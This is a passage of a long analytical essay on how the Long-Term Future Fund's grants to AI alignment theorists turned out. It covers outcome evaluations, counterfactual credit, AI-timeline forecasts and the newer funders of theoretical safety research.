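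The argument is useful because it identifies a hidden assumption, but a developer can't train a system on it. The series came before his $50,000 grant of January 2022. He kept posting on the forum afterwards, including his criticism of natural abstractions, though his published contributions are mainly arguments rather than proofs or experiments.

The outcome of Demski's grant is the hardest to trace. The fund's later public reports don't mention him or the joint paper on decision theory that he had planned to finish. This is weak evidence at best that the grant produced nothing, because the fund rarely published what its grantees went on to do, and he could easily have contributed to work that appeared under other names.

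### How the six compare

| Grantee | Main published work | Use by others | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanessa Kosoy | Regret bounds and prediction algorithms, 2024 to 2026 | Appel, Pathak, and the agent by Aryal and colleagues | Stayed in theory, at the Technion and a small laboratory |
| Alex Flint | Definition of optimisation; failed definitions of knowledge | Discussion on the forum | No second research grant in the fund's public reports |
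| Alex Altair | A formulation of the agent structure problem | Harwood and others in his group | Stayed in theory and founded Dovetail |
| Adam Shimi | Literature review on goal-directedness | Mostly as an introduction to the subject | Moved to Conjecture, then to public advocacy |
| Charlie Steiner | Posts on learning values without a "true" set | Discussion on the forum | Continued to publish posts |
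| Daniel Demski | None traced to the grant | Unknown | Unknown |

Kosoy is ahead on every measure, but she had much more time and money than the others. Her two grants totaled $200,000, while Altair received $8,000, about a month of Kosoy's full stipend.

She is also the only one of the six whose work from these grants clearly appeared at a leading academic conference. The conference's reviewers, like the MIRI researchers whom the fund's managers consulted, were better placed to judge the mathematics than its value for safety.

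## How well can anyone tell whether these grants succeeded?

The publications and later careers of most of the better-known theorists are fairly easy to trace, but it is much harder to tell whether paying them was a good use of the money, and few people have tried. The fullest public attempt is *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, which Nuño Sempere, a researcher and forecaster, published in June 2021. He rated only the grants of November 2018 and April 2019, the first two rounds under the 2018 committee.

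### A quick search for each grantee

Sempere looked up each grantee on Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. He consulted hardly anyone and kept the work short, hoping to get 80% of the value for 20% of the effort. He left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of conflicts of interest. People had told him things without expecting him to evaluate them later.

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
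|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Eleven of the 23 grants (48%) met or beat expectations. This is a lower bound because it counts all six grants with very little information as failures. If all six succeeded, the share would be 17 of 23, or 74%. Weighted by grant size, the bounds are 41% and 76%. Sempere put the success rate at 30 to 40%, which fits his table only if the total includes the five grants he skipped. On that basis, the rate is 39% by number of grants (11 of 28) and 33% by money.

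The lower bound is probably too pessimistic. Sempere was at first inclined to assume that grantees with no trace online had failed. When he followed up on some of them, he found work that they hadn't published or that was hard to find.

When a reader asked whose expectations he meant, Sempere replied that he judged each grant by whether it achieved the purpose the managers had given for it, or something about as valuable. This is a sensible way to compare a video channel with a doctoral student, but it makes success depend on how much the managers hoped for. Habryka funded Turner while doubting that research on side effects would help with the core of alignment, so Turner could exceed expectations without making progress toward a solution.

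Sempere published two of his ratings as examples. He rated Robert Miles, who received $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment, as having done better than expected, because his average audience rose from about 20,000 views per video to 107,000. Sempere added that the more important outcome was whether viewers became researchers or donors, which he couldn't measure. He rated Vyacheslav Matyuhin, who received $50,000 for a community centre in Moscow, as having done as well as expected. That rating relied heavily on Matyuhin's own account, since the centre's website was in Russian.

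At most four of the 28 grants in these rounds paid individuals for conceptual alignment research. These were the $30,000 grants to Turner, Kunapuli, Srinivasan and Girardo, which made up about 12% of the money. The fund also gave $50,000 to MIRI, whose work was largely conceptual. Most of the other grants were for quite different things, such as a two-year postdoc at Harvard on the psychology of effective altruism and $50,000 for an organisation called Ought.

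Sempere showed the other ratings only to some of the fund's managers. He thought a bad rating could hurt people who had taken a risk worth taking, and that a wrong one could do even more damage. Keeping the ratings private was considerate, but nobody else can check them or see how the four theorists did.

Even with the ratings, two years would be too soon to judge theoretical work. Someone evaluating Turner's grant in June 2021 would have found a penalty that worked in SafeLife and a paper on power-seeking that NeurIPS was about to publish. Two years later, they would also have found Turner's note calling his post on the paper's theorems practically irrelevant to alignment.

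Sempere noticed that grantees who already had experience with the kind of work they proposed did much better than the rest. In the comments he added that most of the individuals pursuing a research direction had done visibly well, and that those who hadn't seemed to have vaguer plans. He admitted he might be calling the plans vague because they had failed. His method also favours experienced researchers, who are more likely to publish where he looked.

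### What a success rate can show

One reader's first reaction to the table was that so many successes meant the fund wasn't taking enough risk. Sempere found this odd, since it implies that a fund looks better the more its grants fail, and he worked out when it would be true. If grants are a mixture of duds, sure things and golden tickets, and a sure thing is worth much less than the average of the duds and the golden tickets, then a run of failures is a good sign, because it shows that the managers are choosing risky grants over sure things. But he expected real grants to vary smoothly from useless to enormously valuable, in which case successes are a good sign.

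The same reader replied that the first reaction could be right for another reason. If managers prefer projects that look typical and safe, they may be missing the few extraordinary ones that provide most of the value, and a high success rate would be a symptom of that problem. But the reader decided that the reaction was probably a mistake in this case, because the number of grants that beat or missed expectations doesn't clearly point either way.

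Someone else left out the six grants with unknown outcomes and pointed out that the rest split almost evenly, with six doing better than expected, five about as expected, and six worse. The managers therefore seem to have had roughly accurate expectations. That is a fair reading, but accurate expectations can also be very low.

Several readers noted that the categories have no place for an extreme success, and one observed that the table would look the same if a single grant had produced 99% of the value. This is a serious problem for hits-based giving, and it is worse for the theorists because there are so few of them. Suppose that each of the 33 people in the main ledger had a 2% chance of producing something that matters a great deal. The chance that none of them would is 0.98³³, or about 51%. If each had only a 0.2% chance, it would be about 94%. Even knowing for certain that none of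 the 33 had produced such a result would therefore favor the lower figure by less than two to one.

### Later reviews

The executive director of EA Funds thanked Sempere and suggested paying $2,000 for any evaluation that got enough votes from readers, whatever its conclusion. The fund's own managers published very few such evaluations. In 2024 a critic asked on the Effective Altruism Forum what had come of a $100,000 grant for a video game about AI safety. A manager replied that the fund had commissioned some retrospective evaluation but was unhappy with the results, and agreed that it should do more evaluation publicly.

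The manager who had assessed the video game grant said it looked bad in retrospect. That was fairly easy to judge, because almost two years had passed and nobody could find a game. It is harder to judge a theorist who has no theorem after two years, because they may have failed or may be halfway through.

The managers knew more than outsiders, since grantees sent them progress reports every six months. Zhang and colleagues' report on 2023 and early 2024 described seven grants at length, none of them for conceptual alignment research, and included notes on the outcomes of two. One went to a master's student who had produced several publications and got into four doctoral programmes. The other paid for $1,500 of computing for an experiment on whether language models follow instructions in unfamiliar situations.

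In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, Bergal named seven public grantees whose grants stood out to her as "great". Kosoy is the only theorist among them, and Bergal didn't explain the choice. She wrote that the payout reports and the grants database documented most of the fund's impact. But managers used these mainly to record what they funded and why, so they are a poor guide to results.

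The main outside review after Sempere's is *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* by Giving What We Can, which advises donors on where to give. Giving What We Can recommended the Long-Term Future Fund and allocated it half the budget of its own new fund for reducing catastrophic risks. Its researchers thought the Long-Term Future Fund had high-quality applicants, a good basic process for choosing among them, and plenty of room for more money. They criticised the fund's slow replies to applicants and wanted its managers to record more and better reasoning about their grants.

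Giving What We Can spent about ten working days on each organisation, including planning and correspondence. Its reasons for recommending the fund were about how the fund chose grants, and it didn't report what past grants had achieved. At the time, Giving What We Can and EA Funds were projects of the same legal entity, Effective Ventures.

In *Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund*, Michael Townsend (2023) reviewed a similar fund run by Longview Philanthropy, a grantmaker that advises large donors. He explained that results in this area are hard to judge because experts often disagree about whether a grant does good or harm, there is little direct feedback on which projects had which effects, and people in the field have no agreed measures. He thought the Long-Term Future Fund's process needed more improvement than Longview's, but he didn't take this to mean that Longview's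 grants did more good per dollar. When donors asked for assurances that the Long-Term Future Fund wouldn't pay for harmful work, Zhang and other managers of the fund said they couldn't give strong ones.

Giving What We Can planned to evaluate the fund again, according to *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators*, but the fund closed in 2026. *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) explains that the 2023 review can't support a recommendation of the successor, which has a new team. Giving What We Can approached eight possible evaluators and grantmakers this year, and only one, a fund for nuclear weapons policy, was ready for a review. It plans to evaluate the Transformative AI Fund in early 2027, once that fund has made enough grants. That review will cover new grants, so it probably won't show much about how the theorists' grants turned out.

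### Gaps in the public record

Bergal stopped requiring detailed reports because the managers were struggling to keep up with applications. She also let grantees opt out of public reporting, which she thought brought the fund better opportunities. She said both changes traded one purpose of the fund, helping other people learn from its reasoning, for another, making more good grants.

The 52 grantees who chose not to appear in the April 2023 report received $1.41 million, about 12% of what the fund paid out over the sixteen months the report covered. From May 2023 to March 2024, another 13 grantees, with $529,819, also asked for no public report, and 25 more, with $790,251, asked for an anonymous entry. An anonymous entry gives the amount and purpose but not the name, so a reader can't look up the grantee's work to see what came of the grant.

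The hidden grants total about $2.7 million. If theorists received 8% of that money, the same share they received of the fund's overall spending, the ledger is missing a little over $200,000 in grants to them, compared with the $2 million it contains. But the hidden grants aren't a random sample, and nobody outside the fund can tell whether the people who wanted privacy did better or worse than the others.

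Zhang, who wrote most of the 2024 report, had become slightly more doubtful about grantees' anonymity. It was originally meant to protect people with sensitive personal reasons, or research that would be dangerous to publicise. He suspected that some grantees now asked for it because having a public funder can be annoying. He understood this but thought anonymity made it harder for everyone to learn. Another manager disagreed.

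The one-line entries make the theorists especially hard to judge. Sempere could compare results with the hopes the managers had published, but for most theorists paid after 2021 there is only a one-line description. Almost anything Steiner wrote about value learning would fit the description of his grant.

### Papers, users, careers and real systems

Someone with the complete record would still have to decide what counts as success. Papers appear early and are easy to count, and the critic who asked about the video game also complained that some of the independent researchers hadn't published any. By this measure, Turner and Kosoy did well, but Wentworth would have done poorly in his first few years because he put most of his work in online posts.

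Counting papers can also reward work whose academic presentation misleads readers. In his 2023 write-up for Bergal and colleagues, Habryka wrote that Turner's theorems on power-seeking seemed worth having, but that he deeply regretted their academic presentation because it kept leading people to overestimate how strong they were. He had often seen the same problem in other academic work done partly to make the field look legitimate.

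Use by other people is a better sign of success, since they have to find the idea worth their time. But it takes longer to appear, and a good theory may go unused for years until someone proves the result that makes it practical. It also depends on how many people could use the work. The few who can use a theorem about natural latents mostly share Wentworth's view that abstraction is the right subject, so their interest is weak evidence that the work will help with alignment.

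Grantees' careers can be judged within a few years, even when their theoretical work takes longer. Turner went to Google DeepMind and Shimi to Conjecture, which suggests that the fund had picked capable people. But a grantee can get a good job whether or not their theory was right. Careers are also an awkward measure for a fund that claimed to support work few others would pay for. A theorist who drops agent foundations for a job at an AI company would count as a success, while one who spends ten years on the original problem might count as a failure.

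Use in real AI systems is the measure of success closest to the purpose of the grants, and none of the main research programmes has got that far. This lack of results is strong evidence against projects that should succeed quickly, but almost no evidence against slow ones. Suppose that one theory project in ten will eventually make an AI system safer, but that only one in twenty of those successes would show within seven years. After seven years without results, the chance that a project will succeed falls from 10% to about 9.5%. If nine in ten of the successes would show by then, it falls to about 1%.

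This also means that a hopeless theory can survive for as long as a good one. A funder can partly avoid the problem by forecasting earlier steps and later checking the forecasts. Longview's staff did this for some grants, and when Townsend checked one grant's forecasts from several years earlier, he found that the grantee had met or exceeded them. But forecasts were optional, and the staff checked them only when renewing a grant. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers once told a questioner that it might make sense to start forecasting for larger grants, where the main uncertainties were easy to put into testable form. The uncertainties in theoretical work are often not easy to test in this way.

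### What would have happened without the money?

Even if a theorist produced something valuable, the fund deserves credit only for what wouldn't have happened without its grant. Turner, for example, had already designed his penalty before his first grant, and estimating how much that grant sped up his later work would require knowing what he would have done alongside his teaching without it.

Shared funding makes it harder to tell how much a grant achieved. Miles, for example, also earned about $12,000 a year from supporters. In his case, Sempere mentioned the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit. It gives each contributor the average of what they would add across all the orders in which the contributors could have joined.

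Kosoy's stipend from 2023, half from the fund and half from MIRI, shows why it is hard to credit one funder with the result. If she could only have done the work on full pay, it wouldn't exist without both funders, so each could claim all of it. If half pay would have been enough, either funder could have dropped out without any loss, so neither could claim any of it. The Shapley value gives each funder half the credit in both cases. That is a fair way to divide the credit, but a donor deciding whether to give wants to know which case is real, and can't tell from the amounts each funder paid.

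A grant might also fund good work that makes little difference because someone else had the same idea. The fund gave Logan Smith $40,000 for research that led to work on sparse autoencoders, a method for splitting a network's internal activity into pieces that people can interpret. Anthropic published very similar research at around the same time. Zhang thought that the two together were among the most meaningful advances in AI safety in 2023. A senior figure in the field read a draft and strongly objected that Anthropic's version was much more valuable, because only it gave other researchers enough evidence to build on. Zhang found this plausible but didn't have the expertise to settle it. If the objection is right, the field would have been in nearly the same position without the grant.

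Conceptual researchers face less of this competition. Few people work on natural abstractions, so somebody else probably would not have proved Wentworth's theorems in the same year. The fund's money therefore probably made more difference to whether the work was done. But having so few people in the field also makes it harder to find anyone who can judge whether the work was valuable.

The best evidence would come from the applicants the fund rejected. It turned down more than 60% of applications between January 2022 and April 2023, and rejected applicants near the threshold should look much like the successful ones. The fund also raised its threshold in late 2022, which created a rough experiment. Bergal estimated that the new threshold would have excluded 28% of the grants from earlier that year, so some people funded in the spring had scores that would have meant rejection by December.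 Someone with the fund's files could compare what they did next with what rejected applicants with similar scores did. The comparison wouldn't be clean, because the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founders were major donors to the same causes, had just collapsed, and other jobs and grants became scarcer too. It might still show what a typical small grant achieved, but it couldn't show much about conceptual work, because only seven of the conceptual grants in the ledger date from the ten months before the change, and 28% of seven is about two.

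## Does the case for these grants hold if advanced AI arrives soon?

The case for these grants holds only partly if advanced AI arrives soon. A theory that takes eight years to develop is worth little if people build very capable AI in three. The argument for funding it anyway is that today's methods may fail on stronger systems, and that forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, known as AI timelines, disagree too much for a funder to rely on one. AI systems may also do much of the theoretical work themselves, which would improve the theory's prospects more than it would strengthen the case for paying people to start early.

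### Why pay for theory if time is short?

Someone who expects advanced AI within a few years has good reason to study current models, because companies can apply useful results directly to the next ones. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, made a broader objection in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*. He was sceptical of Paul Christiano, a former head of OpenAI's alignment team, who was trying to solve the problem with mathematical proofs. Aschenbrenner argued that nearly all progress in deep learning had come from experiments, often from crude tricks, and he expected progress in alignment to come the same way. On that view, theoretical work would be a poor choice even if advanced AI were decades away.

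He is right about the record. But crude tricks work because people can try one, watch it fail and try another, which is only safe if the next system is much like the last. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, thinks it may not be, because he expects an AI's abilities to improve very quickly at some point without its alignment keeping up. That would break properties developers had relied on, and years of experiments on earlier models would be a poor guide to the system that matters most. Nobody can check this in advance, which is part of his point, but it also makes his view hard to dispute.

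OpenAI, whose business depends on today's methods, accepts some of this. In February 2026 it gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund created by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). According to Business Today, the company wanted to fund work that would still be useful if current methods stop working on larger systems. In its grant notice *The Alignment Project*, the British government describes today's methods as probably insufficient for future systems. These are reasons for a funder to hedge, but not to back any particular theory.

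Theory may also be less likely to bring advanced AI closer. *What just happened?*, a post on alignment research at the leading AI companies, argues that alignment researchers did a lot to advance AI capabilities over the past decade. The fund's managers faced this concern when they paid $40,000 to turn research on steering language models into an academic paper. Zhang and colleagues explained that better steering could make models more commercially useful and so speed up their development, and that the managers often found such cases hard to decide. A theorem about natural latents carries less of this risk, mainly because nobody knows how to use it yet.

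Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, who helped write that payout report, later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. Larsen was already a fund manager in 2023, according to Bergal and colleagues. The payout report lists $200,000 for Wentworth and funding for Wyeth's doctorate, though anyone who found the *AI 2027* scenario plausible would have had good reason to reject slow theoretical work. The managers didn't publish their individual votes, but Zhang explained that they leaned towards funding a project when one of them was very excited and the others were neutral, so a theorist didn't need to convince everyone.

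None of the seven longer write-ups in that report assesses a grant in light of how soon advanced AI might arrive. The manager who announced the closure in 2026 did discuss the speed of AI progress, and thought the hardest part of grantmaking was noticing underrated ideas and acting on them quickly. The manager also argued, in a piece published by EA Funds, that full-time grantmakers rarely know any area well enough to back promising ideas that others overlook. That could support funding neglected theory, but the manager didn't mention theory.

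### Eight years of work under two forecasts

Suppose an agenda needs eight more years, until October 2034, and is useless if advanced AI arrives first. Its expected value is then its value if finished in time, multiplied by the chance that advanced AI arrives later.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave one of the shorter forecasts of 2026. The Decoder reported in May that he put the chance of an AI system building its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028 at roughly 60%. In June, the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and people with good forecasting records, published a much longer forecast. The median expert in its survey gave an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence would exist before 2100 and, if it did, expected it around 2050. Those two estimates imply about a 40% chance by 2050.

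These figures don't give a chance for 2034, so the simplest approach is to assume that the chance is the same every year. Clark's forecast works out at about one in three a year, and the Institute's at about 2.1%. If h is the yearly chance and n is the number of years the work takes, then

chance of finishing in time = (1 − h)ⁿ

This is (2/3)⁸, or about 4%, for Clark and 0.979⁸, or about 84%, for the Institute. The same agenda is therefore worth about 21 times as much under the Institute's longer forecast.

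The gap is probably too large. The Institute's definition of general intelligence covers nearly all non-physical work, while Clark was forecasting something narrower that might come years earlier. He might also think that if AI hasn't managed this by 2028, it will take much longer. If the remaining 40% of his probability all fell after 2034, the agenda would keep 40% of its value. But the calculation allows no time for developers to adopt the theory once it is finished.

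A funder can give weight to both forecasts. One who thinks Clark is 90% likely to be right, and the Institute 10%, should value the agenda at about 12% of what it would be worth with unlimited time. About 70% of that value comes from the unlikely case in which the Institute is right, which is the argument for keeping some theory in a portfolio. A pseudonymous grantmaker applies this argument in *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* (2026), which lists preparation for longer timelines, with more time for ambitious theory, among the projects worth funding.

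The same funder should value a one-year project at about 70% of its full worth. So the eight-year theory, if finished in time, has to be about six times as valuable per dollar as the one-year project to be the better grant. Soares would probably find that standard easy to meet, because he thinks most other work misses the hardest part of the problem, but Aschenbrenner would not.

### If AI systems do the theory

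AI systems have already sped up work that the fund once paid for. For example, GPT-6 Astra improved Kosoy and Pathak's bound on regret. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors.

Agents have done less well at open-ended research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) describes two cases in which agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results. Two cases is a small sample, and companies have released stronger models since.

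If the agenda's eight years of work proceed at an ordinary pace for two years and AI then triples the speed, the remaining six years of work take two, for a total of four years. If AI instead speeds up the remaining work tenfold, the total is 2.6 years. The last two columns of the table show how much the chance of finishing in time would rise if someone had already done one of the eight years of work.

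| Speed after two years | Years needed | In time, Clark | In time, Forecasting Research Institute | Gain from one year already done, Clark | Gain from one year already done, Forecasting Research Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8 | 4% | 84% | 2.0 points | 1.8 points |
| Three times | 4 | 20% | 92% | 2.9 points | 0.7 points |
| Ten times | 2.6 | 35% | 95% | 1.4 points | 0.2 points |

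Faster research restores much of the agenda's value under Clark's forecast and makes little difference under the other one. But the faster AI does research, the less time early human work saves. If AI works ten times as fast as people, a year of human work done in advance saves only about five weeks.

In the first row, a grant that only brings the work forward by a year is worth about the same under both forecasts. If advanced AI arrives soon, the work will probably be late even with the grant, and if it arrives much later, the work will probably be finished in time without it. The difference between 4% and 84% matters only if nobody would do the work without the grant. That is closer to the truth for a subject like natural abstractions, which has perhaps ten researchers at most.

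The table holds only if AI can help with the theory before it becomes dangerous, which may not happen. Clark thinks AI will probably have built its own successor by late 2028, two years from now. A system that can do the theory ten times faster might be the one the theory was meant to make safe.

Early human work could still be useful if it does something AI systems do badly, most likely choosing definitions. In the regret problem, Kosoy and Pathak had already decided what the learner should know and what would count as success. Lean can check that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not whether those definitions accurately describe power, concepts or goals. An AI system might well have proved Turner's theorems on power-seeking quickly, but they would still have been about perfectly optimal agents, which almost nobody trains.

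The pseudonymous grantmaker therefore wants to fund work that directs automated research towards theory, especially proofs that would hold for systems far more capable than people. The grantmaker fears that AI systems will otherwise mostly automate small experimental advances. Directing them towards theory would need only a few theorists, but those theorists would have to be ready when the AI systems were.

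### Looking where the light is

Wentworth thinks the field has already given up most of its harder, riskier research. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, a December 2024 post, he wrote that he had hoped researchers would agree on good basic concepts and then make much faster progress, but that this hope was "basically dead". He compared most of them to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

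His explanation starts with short grants. Suppose two new researchers each have a few months to work. Alice looks for a way to get an AI to reveal what it knows. She learns why this is so hard, realises that she is getting nowhere and moves to policy work. Bob works on AI debate and produces some small, tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. After enough rounds of grants, most of the researchers who remain are like Bob.

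The fund's managers were exposed to this because they often judged renewals by what a theorist had published. Wentworth also describes people who avoid the hardest part of a problem and then find a reason to work on something easier, such as the hope that near-term AI systems will solve the harder problems later. He treats that hope as an excuse, but after the mathematics of 2026 it looks more like a serious, though risky, plan.

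Wentworth acknowledges that the process he describes would produce the same field even if the easy problems were the right ones. This is the weak point in his argument, and if advanced AI is three years away, Bob may be doing exactly what he should. A later reviewer of the post argued that much of what Wentworth calls looking under the streetlight is sensible prioritising by tractability. The reviewer also wrote that Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of researchers in MATS, the mentoring programme, and cited Leo Gao's comment that in many fields most work is poor and a few people do good work anyway.

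Another reviewer found the account of flinching insightful but thought people with good taste can do excellent alignment research by following their curiosity, without aiming at the whole problem. Of the fund's own theorists, Kosoy liked the post, but Gietelink Oldenziel, who had helped organise a conference that Wentworth praised in it, complained that Wentworth didn't try to understand the work he criticised.

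In the comments, a reader partly blamed MIRI for the change, because it had done more than anyone to promote agent foundations and then "essentially declared defeat". Many people took this to mean that any similar approach was doomed. The reader thought the broad goals of agent foundations were essential to any serious attempt at alignment. These views are compatible, since a theory could be necessary even if there isn't enough time to finish it.

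### Who pays theorists now

The fund's payout reports describe no grants after spring 2024, so they don't show whether it still paid for work on the theory of agents in 2025 and 2026. At the end of 2024, its managers said they planned new work on information security and perhaps on AI control, which means preventing harm from AI systems even if they are not aligned. The 2025 paper on natural latents includes an acknowledgment of the fund, but that may be for Wentworth's January 2024 grant.

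By then he had another source of money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists grants that its evaluators advised Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, to make. They include the following, nearly all for researchers in or close to agent foundations.

| Recipient | Connection | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Eisenstat Research Program | Led by Sam Eisenstat, who also works on abstraction | $593,000 |
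| John Wentworth | Natural abstractions | $258,000 |
| Agent Foundations Field Network | Two grants, for technical research and algorithm design | $244,000 |
| David Lorell | Wentworth's collaborator | $230,000 |
| James Payor | Leads his own research | $202,000 |
| Computational Rational Agents Laboratory | Kosoy's laboratory | $140,000 |
| Total | | $1,667,000 |

That is about 5% of the $34.33 million recommended in the round, but more than four-fifths of what the Long-Term Future Fund paid individual conceptual researchers in five years. Wentworth won $200,000 of his total as an advance, called a speculation grant, before the round finished. Some of the recommendations might not become grants, because Tallinn can drop any that are too difficult to arrange.

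Some of the evaluators were already sympathetic to this kind of work. Soares and Malo Bourgon, who both help run MIRI, were two of the six members of the round's main panel. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, sat on another panel. In his guide for donors, *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz (2025) wrote that he still valued agent foundations and other research outside the dominant methods. He also argued for unconditional grants to good researchers, because constant applications push people towards work that others can easily judge. Hubinger's argument for tenure is much the same.

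Evaluators have little time to judge unfamiliar theory. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, reported that more than 200 applications remained after a first filter in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round, and that each evaluator was expected to spend 30 hours, or about nine minutes per application. He usually spent longer, sometimes several times as long, but an evaluator with nine minutes to assess Kosoy's mathematics would have to rely on her reputation. The fund expected to announce the round's main recommendations in September.

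Governments and companies now pay for theory as well, mostly through institutions. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes the Alignment Project's first round, which drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions and funded 60 projects. The total budget has grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million. The subjects include learning theory, economics, cryptography and computational complexity, and UK AISI chose areas it thought the AI safety community underrated.

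Some of this research is quite theoretical. For example, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying a training method meant to reach solutions with a known probability distribution, so that developers could predict what training will produce. But they plan to test it on modern networks at a meaningful scale. The reviewers also scored each proposal on feasibility and on whether anyone could act on the results. It would be hard for a theory of agents without settled definitions to meet those criteria.

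Mathematicians may have a more direct route. In September 2026 Astral Codex Ten reported that Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medalist, was founding the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. It hopes to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January and to have 30 to 100 by September 2027. Even 30 would nearly match the 33 conceptual researchers the fund supported in five years. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, another co-writer of *AI 2027*, recommended the institute to mathematicians as work that AI can't automate. That was a bold claim to make a few weeks before OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, and it is more likely to hold for choosing problems than for proving theorems.

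Funding for AI safety is also becoming less scarce. Hazell (2026) estimated in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that 30 to 60 people worldwide direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year to AI safety, and expected the total to pass $1 billion soon. Much of the new money is for organisations. Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind, for instance, offers founders up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation around it. A theorist who needs $60,000 to work independently isn't an obvious applicant for this kind of funding.

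For that person, the nearest replacement for the fund is probably Habryka's new platform, Lightcone Commons. It accepts individuals and expects to distribute between $15 million and $25 million in its first round, about $2 million of it from the Long-Term Future Fund. Funders and evaluators can't veto each other's choices, so an applicant can get a grant if just one funder trusts one evaluator who is enthusiastic about theory. The confirmed evaluators include Habryka, Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI. Applicants to the first round should hear by about 23 October 2026.
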